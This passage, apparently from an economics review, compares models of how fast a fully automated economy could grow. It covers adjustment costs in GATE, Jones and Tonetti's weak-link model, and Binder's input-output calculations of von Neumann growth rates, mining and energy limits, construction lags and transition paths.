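where *i* is the new capital added in a year, spending and *i* are both fractions of the existing stock, and *a* is one year by default. Each unit of new capital therefore costs 1 + *a* × *i*/2 times its normal price. (The parameter table says that investing 100% of the stock in a year wastes about 70% of the money, but the formula gives 27%.)

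Doubling the stock in a year at a steady rate, while replacing what wears out, means adding new capital at a rate of 0.76. By the formula, the extra cost is then 38%. It ranges from 19% to 76% over the values of *a* that Epoch considers plausible, half a year to two years. In an economy where investment pays for itself within a year or so, an extra cost of this size would slow growth somewhat but not stop it.

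Epoch's default for *a* comes from studies of normal times. One of them, Groth (2005), used British data from 1970 to 2000 and estimated *a* at roughly 1 to 3 years. Epoch chose the low end of that range. When firms add new capital equal to 10% of the stock in a year, the formula implies a surcharge of 5%. Data from normal times cannot show whether costs would follow the same curve at seven or eight times that pace, or shoot up when every supplier has a full order book.

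Epoch models computing hardware as much harder to expand, citing the specialised machines and chemicals that chipmakers need. It assumes, based on judgement rather than measurement, that costs rise with the fourth power of the expansion rate instead of the square. It sets the adjustment time at two years, based on how long chip factories take to build. By this formula, doubling the world's computing capacity in a year costs about ten times the normal price per unit. The cost is 2.3 times the normal price with the mildest settings in Epoch's range and about 150 times with the harshest.

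If Epoch gave ordinary capital the same cost curve as chips, an economy could hardly double every year. Gear grinders and large transformers may be more like chips than houses in this respect, but GATE can't treat them separately from other capital. It also has no construction lag, so enough spending can always speed up growth.

### Weak links in the historical record

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti combine tasks in much the same way as GATE but expect much slower growth. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links" and base their forecast on how automation has affected growth in the past.

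No official statistics record how many tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in each sector and judge when machines took them over. They call this a "heroic measurement". By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti combine these shares with official data on productivity and incomes to estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

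Firms switch from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no new tasks had been automated since 1950, 87% of later productivity growth would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did. The tasks not yet automated, the weak links, would soon have limited the gains from better machines.

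Computers provide some support for this view. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of business income that goes to computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. When inputs are complements, a large increase in one lowers its price so much that its share of income falls.

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, half of GATE's default. They reason that published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, like those Epoch used, are an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because they include the gains from moving tasks from workers to machines. If AI did an unlimited amount of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3. It would rise by half at 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75.

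To project future growth, they add a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. If machines improve at the rate they have across American business, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster scenario, modeled income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

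Φ measures the strength of this loop when the share of human tasks approaches zero without reaching it. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, growth settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. Φ is 0.95 when the model is calibrated to American business and 2.06 when it is calibrated to computers. With population growing by 1% a year, even a Φ of 0.95 implies eventual growth of about 19% a year, though not for generations. Weak links therefore delay fast growth in this model but do not necessarily prevent it.

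The long-run result is also sensitive to parameter values. In a version from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and got a Φ of 1.4 for American business, which means growth without limit. They also changed other values between the versions, so the elasticity alone doesn't explain the difference. The near-term result changed little, with income in 2060 at 19% above trend in the earlier version and 13% in the later one. A one-time increase of 25% in research productivity mattered more, raising the gain after twenty years from 4% to 22%.

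Much of the gap between GATE and the weak-link model comes from how quickly each assumes a task becomes abundant once a machine can do it. In GATE, the planner can assign huge numbers of digital workers to a task soon after AI can do it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a newly automated task starts out no cheaper than before and improves by a few per cent a year. GATE's assumption seems more accurate for software that anyone can copy, and Jones and Tonetti's for work that needs a new machine each time.

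### When no task needs a person

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of weak links have been automated. A natural reply is that AI and robots will automate them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts that robots will match people at general physical work around the end of this decade and that growth will reach at least 30% by 2040. When the post was written, the fastest scenario in Jones and Tonetti's work had growth of 13% in 2040, with an elasticity of 0.2.

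In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in the reply, if machines eventually do every task, output again depends only on capital, as in the AK model, and growth explodes. Jones and Tonetti and the blogger disagree mainly about when that will happen. Jones and Tonetti extend trends from decades of automation by special-purpose machines, while the blogger thinks that AI which can learn many kinds of work has broken the trend, too recently for their data to show it.

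The blogger also questions which tasks count. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include looking after a confused patient with dementia, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. All of these are part of GDP, but none is needed to make a robot, so a limit on GDP need not limit the output of steel or electricity. But the list also includes rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a difficult business deal, and a company that builds factories needs both.

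The post also claims, less convincingly, that the elasticity "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is true if all the remaining inputs can grow at the same rate, because the economy then never has to substitute one for another. But the post also expects limits on energy to hold back growth after 2030. If energy grows more slowly than the other inputs, the ease of replacing it matters just as much as the ease of replacing people did.

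Jones and Tonetti list a paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek among those that find explosive growth possible when AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. But research can have weak links too, and they also cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones suggesting that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even after it automates research and development.

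### Whether a task can stand for a supplier

The algebra of these models still works for supply chains if each task is treated as a supplier, but several of the assumptions behind it no longer fit. For example, if 95% of suppliers could expand without limit and 5% could not, the table above would give a ceiling, but that ceiling would depend on those assumptions.

Mobility matters most. The 400-fold ceiling assumes that workers move from automated tasks to the remaining ones, and that move alone accounts for a factor of 20. People can retrain, and a general-purpose robot can switch jobs with new software, but a gear plant cannot become a chip plant. For existing factories, the column for workers who stay is therefore the better guide. It lowers the ceiling from 400× to 20× at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 72× to 3.6× at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti's model allows even more mobility than GATE,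 since firms can shift capital as well as labour to whichever task needs it.

The elasticity may also be too high. Both models take it from evidence on how the whole economy replaces workers with capital, much of which covers long periods. A robot maker that runs out of bearings needs another part that fits, and such replacements are much harder to make in the short run.

The CES function also has only one layer. Every task contributes directly to final output, and no task is an input to another, so a shortage of bearings cannot spread to grinding machines and then to gears. The many complementary tasks give these models a kind of input diversity, but not supply-chain depth.

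The supplier version is more favourable to growth in one respect, because robots and building crews can put up more gear plants, whereas the number of people cannot grow quickly. The fixed 5% is therefore only a starting point, and the ceiling rises as new plants open. How well a task stands in for a supplier depends on the period. Over decades, capital can move almost as freely as the models assume, because firms build new plants where they need them, but most of it cannot move during the first few doublings.

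In Jones and Tonetti's treatment of permanent human tasks, the scarce inputs grow, but slowly. Output rises towards the ceiling and can then grow only as fast as people improve at those tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Suppose instead that the scarce 5% are suppliers whose capacity doubles every four years, and that the elasticity is 0.3. Unlimited supplies of everything else would raise output to at most 3.6 times its initial level, less than two doublings. The whole economy would then double every four years, however quickly its robots could copy themselves.

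## Input-output models: the fastest growth today's recipes allow

An input-output model gives each industry its own suppliers, which have suppliers in turn, so it counts both the steel in a machine tool and the machine tools in a steel mill. The weak-link models, by contrast, have a single layer of tasks. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the input-output method in the 1930s. In an August 2026 essay, Binder writes that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could return to war production. Leontief's accuracy suggests that industries change their inputs slowly enough for five-year projections to work, at least in an economy growing at ordinary speed.

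The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if its recipes never changed and it consumed nothing. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder does this calculation for the United States, assuming that robots and computers replace all workers and that every industry otherwise keeps buying what it buys today.

### From recipes to a growth rate

If nobody consumes or exports anything, then for every good

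output = intermediate inputs + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital.

For all goods at once, this becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

*x* is the list of outputs. *A* is a grid of numbers showing how much of each good producers use up to make one unit of each other good. *B* shows how much of each good they need as capital per unit of yearly output, and *D* shows how much of that capital wears out each year. An economy growing at a rate *g* must add *g* times its existing capital every year, which gives the last term.

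Finding the growth rate and the mix of outputs is an eigenvalue problem. The Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one growth rate, the von Neumann growth rate, is consistent with a mix in which every output is positive.

An economy with two products shows how it works:

| To make one unit a year of | Machines used up | Energy used up | Machines installed as capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
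| Energy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Suppose this economy makes 100 machines a year and nothing wears out. Making the machines takes 10 units of energy, and producing energy uses a tenth of all energy output, so the economy must produce 11.1 units. Making the machines uses up 20 of them and producing the energy uses up another 1.1, which leaves 78.9 for new capital. The machine factories already contain 50 machines and the power stations 22.2, or 72.2 in all. The stock can therefore grow at 78.9/72.2, or about 1.09 a year, and it doubles in under eight months. If a tenth of the stock wore out each year, the growth rate would be 0.1 lower.

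No other mix can sustain faster growth. With less energy, some machine factories would stand idle, and with more, some power stations would have no customers.

Ignoring energy altogether would give a growth rate of 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 a year, and a doubling time of about five months. If energy needed three times as much capital, growth would fall to 0.68 a year and the doubling time would be about a year. A sector's share of capital matters much more than its share of output. Energy is only a tenth of output here, but power stations hold 31% of the capital, so tripling their capital needs raises the economy's total by 62%.

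Forethought's ratio of capital to value added has the same form as 72.2/78.9 but leaves out the equipment of suppliers outside manufacturing.

### The American economy in 400 sectors

Binder takes the recipes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's 2017 tables, the most recent detailed set, and uses 398 sectors. Each number in *A* is an industry's purchases of one good divided by that industry's output. Both are measured in dollars, since nobody tracks millions of products in tonnes and kilowatt-hours.

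The data on capital are coarser. The Bureau reports stocks of equipment and structures for only about 70 industries, so each detailed sector gets the capital intensity of its broader industry. Makers of gear grinders and lawnmowers, for example, count as equally capital-intensive because both are in machinery. Other records divide each industry's stock into about 60 kinds of asset, such as trucks and metalworking machines, and Binder matches each kind to the sector that makes it. Binder also adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities, which factories depend on but private accounts leave out.

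The model has no foreign trade, so American industry has to make everything it now imports, using American recipes. A specialised machine that only one foreign firm can build becomes an ordinary product of the US machinery sector. This does not mean the result depends on the United States being unusual. With coarser tables for other rich countries, Binder finds growth rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States in between at 0.54. (Binder sets aside higher figures for Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with the data.)

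Two extra sectors supply labour. One makes robot bodies at $30,000 each, and each body works around the clock and replaces about four people. The other runs data centres, where a $425,000 server does the thinking of 130 workers. The figure of 130 rests on the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match a human brain, but his plausible range spans four orders of magnitude.

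No official table has a recipe for a humanoid robot. Binder makes one by blending the recipes of existing industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment. It assumes the same plant as a car factory. The dozens of reducers in a humanoid are counted only as part of average machinery, so the recipe doesn't reflect how hard they are to make.

### From a one-year doubling to two

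The growth rate depends heavily on how many hours factories run, so Binder repeats the calculation for several levels of use. The "emergency" level, based on a Census Bureau survey of what plants could produce, assumes they run day and night as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last column shows a theoretical maximum with no downtime. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between these two levels. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above.

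| Growth rate per year | Current use | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Industry pays for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to start work | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Under emergency operation, output doubles in 1.2 years if consumption is not deducted and in 2.2 years if it is. Both figures are for the whole system, with every sector growing at the same rate.

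The calculation also takes into account that some plants already run day and night. In Binder's data, utilities run the equivalent of 140 hours a week and can gain little from longer hours, while construction sites work only 40 and could gain a lot.

Consumption lowers the growth rate more than any other row. Binder uses a standard formula for how much a patient planner would save:

growth = (*g* − ρ)/η,

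where *g* is the von Neumann rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The last row of the table fits a ρ of 0.10 and an η of 1.5. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. At 1, the economy under emergency operation would double in 1.4 years, and at 2, in 2.8 years. A reader who thinks the other assumptions are sound can still reach quite different answers depending on how much the owners of the machines want to spend.

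The August essay more optimistically estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. This matches the growth rates before mining costs and lags are included. If full reinvestment gives a growth rate of 0.59 per year, reinvesting half gives a doubling time of 28 months.

An economy growing at the maximum rate would also make very different things from today's:

| Sector | Share of output today | Share at maximum growth |
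|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The first six sectors grow from a tenth of output to more than three-fifths, and machinery's share rises 16-fold. Binder warns against taking the shares literally, since they use current prices, which would change a great deal. But the general pattern is hard to avoid, because an economy needs factories and the machines in them to make more factories. Robots make up very little of output because each one replaces so much labour for its price.

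### Why a costly input can hardly matter

Including the cost of robots and computing lowers the emergency growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79. If both cost ten times as much, the rate falls to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from about ten and a half months to a year and a half. In the August essay, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly, which seems too strong for a fall of 42%. A tenfold price is plausible for robots. It would be $300,000, and *Part 1* puts today's humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands, though Binder expects mass production to bring this down, as it did for cars.

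Mining gives a wider range of results. Binder multiplies the capital that each kind of mine needs and recalculates the growth rate, starting from 0.788:

| What needs more capital | 2× | 5× | 10× | 20× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.786 | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.751 |
| Coal | 0.783 | 0.769 | 0.747 | 0.706 |
| Iron, gold, silver and other ores | 0.779 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.643 |
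| Oil and gas | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.233 |
| All mining | 0.695 | 0.498 | 0.320 | 0.166 |

Copper and its neighbours can become 20 times as capital-intensive while reducing the growth rate by only 5%. The two-product economy shows why. If a sector holds a share *s* of all capital and its capital needs rise *k*-fold, total capital rises by a factor of 1 + *s*(*k* − 1), and growth falls by about the same factor. The top row of the table implies an *s* of about 0.25%, so a 20-fold rise increases total capital by 19 × 0.25%, or just under 5%.

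Oil and gas have an effective share of about 8% of capital. A twentyfold increase then cuts growth by 70%, somewhat more than the simple rule gives, because the extra equipment must also be replaced as it wears out.

The same reasoning would apply to reducers or bearings. Their makers could need 20 times as much plant and the economy's growth would barely slow, as long as the economy could build that plant. In Binder's model it always can, because on the maximum-growth path every sector gets whatever capital it needs to keep pace. The model represents difficulty in supplying an input only as a high cost, so it leaves out inputs whose supply cannot be expanded in time at any price.

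### Copper, oil and electricity

As miners turn to poorer ore, they need more capital per tonne of metal because they have to process more rock. Copper ore held about 2% metal in 1900 and holds about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital means mining roughly as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that copper mines would need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne if the economy doubled, twice as much if it grew fivefold, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. The capital needed per tonne of iron and aluminium would hardly change. Using realistic figures for all metals, Binder finds from the table that the growth rate would fall by only about 0.02.

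This covers the first few doublings. At 0.59 a year, an economy is ten times its original size after four years, and by then copper ore would be down to about 0.15% copper. At around 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains and is held within ordinary rock, where extracting it takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that smooth extrapolation probably breaks down near that point, and expects users to switch to aluminium, which conducts well enough if the wires have about 60% more cross-sectional area. That is a reasonable expectation for cables, but the switch changes the recipe, so the fixed-recipe model gets past its worst metal shortage only by relying on a substitution it doesn't include.

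Some scarce metals come out of the ground mixed with others. Magnets for high-temperature use contain a little dysprosium, and getting enough of it might mean mining 50 to 100 times its weight in other, unwanted rare earths. Binder treats the extra mining as a cost, though it would be small.

Oil runs short much sooner. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, out of about 1,500 billion that producers can still recover. A fivefold expansion would take more than the recoverable supply. A commenter on *Part 1* pointed out that companies already make oil from gas and coal, though on a small scale.

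Binder also models an economy that gives up fossil fuels and runs on electricity. Power plants of this kind need more capital:

| Energy source | Growth rate, 2023 costs | Growth rate, projected 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Fossil fuels (today's mix) | 0.79 | – |

A reader pointed out, and Binder agreed, that four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night, so the true solar figure is probably lower. The wind figure includes no storage.

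The earlier summary table accounts for the loss of cheap fossil fuels by doubling mining's capital needs, which lowers growth only to 0.70. Full electrification lowers growth much further. Applying Binder's construction lags to the 0.45 rate, with half the capital in structures, gives growth of about 0.40 and a doubling time of 1.7 years, or about three and a half years with the same allowance for consumption as before. Growth would still be many times faster than today's, but the "about a year" figure is for an economy that still burns fossil fuels.

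### What waiting costs

So far, capital has started work the moment someone makes it. Suppose instead that it takes a time τ to go into service. An economy growing at a rate *g* will by then be larger by a factor of e^(*g* × τ), so it has to set aside that much more of today's output. The balance equation becomes

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *g* × e^(*g*τ) × *Bx*.

The effect of a delay now depends on the growth rate itself, so Binder finds the rate by repeated guessing. In the two-product economy, a six-month lag lowers growth from 1.09 to 0.75, a one-year lag to 0.60, and a two-year lag to 0.45.

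Long lags also reduce the benefit of better machines. If a new design halved the capital needed for everything, the two-product economy would grow twice as fast with no lag. With a one-year lag, growth would rise by only about half, from 0.60 to 0.89.

For the American economy under emergency operation, Binder finds:

| Lag for equipment | No lag for structures | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
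| None | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 months | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6 months | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

These lags are average waiting times. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time, and a six-month lag means a factory takes a year to build. Most factories take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Binder's summary assumes a six-month lag for structures, which is cautious if robots build around the clock. Its one-month lag for equipment is less cautious, because some specialised machines take over a year to arrive. Raising the equipment lag to six months would lengthen the doubling time by only a couple of months.

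A later version of the model gives each sector its own lag but counts only production time. It assigns a large power transformer three months, although buyers now wait years for one, because it treats the rest of the wait as a queue. This is right for steady growth, since transformer makers would have expanded along with everyone else and the queue would be gone. But a firm that orders a transformer in the first year of the boom would still face the queue, and the model leaves out that delay.

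### Recipes from 1947

*Part 3* of the series tests the strong assumption that each product has only one recipe. American firms chose today's methods when labour was expensive and capital cheap. If robots made labour cheap, firms would want methods that use more labour and less equipment, as older methods often do. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people per tonne than a modern mill but used less machinery. When a reader asked about China, Binder had no reliable data but expected somewhat faster growth there because production uses more labour. Binder also noted that old American tables give faster growth. The free-labour growth rate for the United States has more than halved since 1947.

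Binder therefore lets the model choose among recipes from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Each year's recipes act like a separate economy, which can trade goods that are similar enough across the decades, such as electricity and aluminium. Each economy has to provide its own construction, business services and other products that have changed too much to trade. For example, an aluminium smelter built to the 1972 recipe uses builders and lawyers from the 1972 economy. Only the 2017 economy can make robots and computers, which it ships to the rest.

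Of the 398 sectors, 97 make something Binder can compare with a product in at least one older table. The model searches for the combination of recipes with the fastest growth. With lags included and only one recipe per product, growth is 0.68 a year. Removing what exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments and truck cabs, raises it to 0.88. Adding older recipes for the most comparable goods, those measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, brings it to 1.12.

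With all 97 sectors, better management and cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, growth reaches 1.69 to 1.84 a year. The argument for shorter-lived equipment is that a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of its life in an economy many times larger than the one it was built for. But the limits on how far designers could trade lifespan for lower cost are estimates by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. Binder's overall range for *Part 3* is 1 to 2 a year, or doubling times of four to eight months.

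A wider choice of recipes can only raise the maximum, so fixed proportions are a cautious assumption for steady growth. But the test mainly concerns the trade-off between labour and capital. Each old recipe is as rigid as the modern one, and the model picks it because it is cheap when every input is available. The test therefore doesn't show what a factory does when one particular bearing is missing. The old methods also need their own supply chains, so using a 1947 mill would first require reviving the firms that made its equipment.

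### Possible or likely

In July 2026, Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series for Forethought's podcast. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the episode on a discussion forum, thought Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Binder accepts part of this. *Part 1* says that economists who predict slow growth may be right if full automation never happens, but that they are then making a claim about technology rather than economics. This is fair to the calculation, which assumes full automation and gives no reason to expect it. In the August essay, Binder argues separately that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and that robot hardware is already good enough. If a few tasks still need people, Binder relies on the 20-fold ceiling described earlier and expects AI to take over those tasks before the economy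 reaches it.

Binder thinks slow adoption would only delay the explosion. Nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, so a few more years for firms to adopt it add little to the uncertainty. Regulation might do more, but Binder's lag table suggests that delay alone would not prevent explosive growth. If permits and inspections stretched the building of every factory to four years, the average wait would be two years, and the economy would still double in about a year and a half.

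A ban would be different, but Binder argues that competition would discourage one. A state or country that kept robots out would see its neighbours get rich, and even an agreement between the United States and China would leave every other country free to build. Binder also expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one saved everything while the other saved half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after two years.

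A reader of *Part 1* doubted that anyone would want so much output, and asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that factories can go on building factories without customers, and that arms races have no natural limit. The first reader considered these special scenarios rather than the normal extension of today's economy. The disagreement matters a good deal for the estimate. Consumer demand might support many doublings, since Binder puts the output needed to give everyone the life of a wealthy American at over ten times today's. But growth near the maximum means spending most of that output on machinery for years, which only rivalry or unusual patience would make attractive.

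The competition argument also assumes that a country that wants to grow this fast can. In a comment on the series, Binder distinguishes how fast an economy could grow starting with today's equipment from how fast it could grow with equipment chosen for growth, and says that *Part 1* is about the second. The United States currently makes too little machinery and raw metal to grow at anything like these rates, as *Part 2* explains, so its first doublings would take longer.

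## From today's economy to fast growth: a sector-by-sector transition model

The growth rates in the previous section apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. American industry does not make that mix, since machinery is about 1% of its output and would have to be 17%. Until the mix changes, the economy grows more slowly than those rates, so its first doubling takes longer.

The two-product economy from the previous section shows how much the starting mix matters. In its fastest-growing mix, it makes nine machines for every unit of energy and grows at 1.09 a year. Suppose it instead makes 20 machines and 100 units of energy a year, and households use 88 of those units. Production uses up 14 machines a year, leaving 6 to add to the 210 already in factories and power stations. If the owners spread the new machines evenly, everything would grow at about 3% a year, much like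 today's world economy.

Now suppose households keep using 88 units and the owners put about 70% of the new machines into machine factories. Machine output doubles after 1.2 years, but energy takes 4.4 years. The next two energy doublings take one year and about nine months, approaching a steady pace of one doubling every seven and a half months. The recipes stay the same throughout. Energy's first doubling is slow because the economy starts with so few machines that make machines.

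Before turning to real industries, Binder does a simpler calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*. Investors put a fraction *f* of GDP each year into a fully automated sector, which buys what it needs from the rest of the economy and reinvests everything it makes. If *g* is the von Neumann growth rate and *c* is the economy's capital intensity, then

time until the new sector matches today's economy = ln(1 + *g* × *c*/*f*)/*g*.

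Americans spend about 13% of GDP on physical capital, which Binder treats as a rough upper limit for *f*. At that rate, the economy doubles in about five years. At 0.1% of GDP, it doubles in about twelve years, because a sector that starts 130 times smaller only has to double seven more times. But this calculation assumes that investors can buy any mix of goods, including far more machine tools than manufacturers produce.

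### What the planner chooses

Binder's full transition model divides the American economy into 71 sectors, since the 398-sector version takes too long to solve. At every moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capital to build in each sector. Two limits apply to every sector:

output ≤ installed capacity

new capital + replacement of worn-out capital ≤ output − intermediate inputs − consumption − net exports

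The second limit applies to each good separately, so a surplus of restaurant meals cannot make up for a shortage of machinery. The planner may leave any plant idle, but a sector's capital can shrink only as fast as it wears out. In the basic version, consumption stays at today's level so that nobody becomes poorer. Net exports also stay fixed, so the extra machines must come from American factories.

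Because all the limits are linear, the model is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Binder divides the future into short steps and has a computer find the path that leaves the planner with as much capacity as possible at the end, in the proportions that grow fastest.

The turnpike theorem implies that this choice of goal makes little difference over a long enough period. Panek (2022) explains the name with a comparison to road travel. On a long enough trip, a driver will go out of the way to take a motorway (a turnpike, in American usage). Similarly, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in 30 years should first build up machinery, metals and construction, then keep the economy at the mix of sectors that grows fastest, and turn to shoes only near the end.

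Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow published the original turnpike theorem in 1958. Tsukui (1966) proved a strong version in *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System* for the family of models that Binder uses, including cases where industries can choose between recipes. Keeler (1970) summarises the theory in *A Twisted Turnpike* by saying that long and efficient paths stay near the fastest-growing mix "most of the time".

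The first doubling, however, happens before the economy reaches the turnpike, when the planner's goal matters more. In the two-product economy, a planner who cared only about doubling energy would put every new machine into power stations after about three and a quarter years, and energy would double after 3.9 years instead of 4.4. Binder concludes that energy production "cannot double within the first two years", but the calculation doesn't quite prove this, because its planner isn't trying to double energy as soon as possible.

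### Months for machinery, years for electricity

The table shows how long utilities' output takes to double in each of Binder's three scenarios, with no construction lag. Emergency operation again means running plants day and night.

| Scenario | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Doubling time at the steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 years | 1.7 years | 1.4 years | 1.2 years |
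| Paid-for robots and computing, current hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| Paid-for robots and computing, emergency operation | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |

The pattern is the same as in the two-product economy. By the third doubling, utilities are growing almost as fast as the recipes allow. Paying for robots and computing adds only a couple of months to the first doubling, but longer hours shorten it by nearly two years.

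Some of that saving probably comes from existing power stations. In Binder's data, utilities run for the equivalent of 140 of the week's 168 hours and at 73% of capacity. Without any new plant, they could produce 20% more going by the first figure or 37% more going by the second, which is about a quarter to almost half of a doubling on a log scale. Longer hours also let machinery makers produce more equipment from the start.

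Machinery and primary metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Machinery and metals can grow quickly because, unlike utilities, they are small compared with what the expansion needs, so the rest of the economy can easily supply them.

The expansion depends on very fast growth in machinery. Suppose that by the time utilities double, total output has also doubled, with half of it in today's mix and half in the fastest-growing mix. Machinery output would then be about 16 times today's, which takes four doublings. Under emergency operation, those doublings would have to happen within 2.4 years, or about one every seven months. Longer hours could supply part of the first doubling, but after that the makers of gear grinders and bearings would need new plants, which would themselves need grinders and bearings.

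Robots are less of an obstacle in this model. Under emergency operation, their number passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder finds the early part of this path broadly comparable with Epoch AI's estimate based on parts suppliers.

In an actual market, prices, rather than a planner, would have to allocate resources. In the August essay, Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. Higher prices would bring idle factories back into use, and factory employment might rise during the boom. Binder also writes that machine tools would be in short supply. In this account, electricity output doubles in about four years and again in another two.

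### Construction lags and saving

The table above leaves out construction lags. Binder considers an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years realistic if robots build around the clock. The next table, for emergency operation, combines construction lags with limits on saving (the share of GDP that goes into new and replacement capital). Each cell gives the years to the first doubling of utilities, then the additional years to the second.

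| Share of GDP saved, at most | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rate considered | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

A half-year lag delays the first doubling by about a year and a half, and a one-year lag delays it by about three years. The delay is about three times the lag because the expansion happens in rounds, each of which has to wait for the one before. New machine-tool plants have to open before they can equip the machinery plants that will equip the power stations. The model also starts with nothing under construction, so no new capacity opens until the first lag has passed. This assumption is slightly too pessimistic, since builders always have some factories and power stations half finished.

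In Binder's central case, with 50% saving and a half-year lag, output first doubles in 4.3 years and then doubles again in 2.3. Binder describes the second doubling as approaching the maximum growth rate. With the same lag and full reinvestment, the maximum rate would double output in about 1.3 years. Most of the gap between 2.3 and 1.3 years comes from consumption.

Saving more than about 70% of GDP does not speed up the first doubling. When people give up haircuts and restaurant meals, they free up barbers' shops and kitchens, which can't make machine tools. Once the plants that make machinery and metals are working at capacity, there is nothing useful to buy with further savings until new plants open. A growth model with a single stock of capital can't show this limit, because in such a model any output that people don't consume can become any kind of capital.

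Saving matters more later. With no lag, capping saving at 50% adds only 0.2 years to the first doubling but half a year to the second, when the economy has enough machinery plants to use the money. Even if people consume 80% of GDP, utilities double in under six years.

Binder also tests a version in which consumption grows at a fixed rate each year. Several sectors already sell all their spare output to consumers, so Binder gives them a year to expand before consumption starts growing. Even with a high rate of consumption growth, the first doubling takes about 3.2 years instead of 2.4. In the basic version, consumption never grows, and the savings rate passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder accepts that no real economy would do this.

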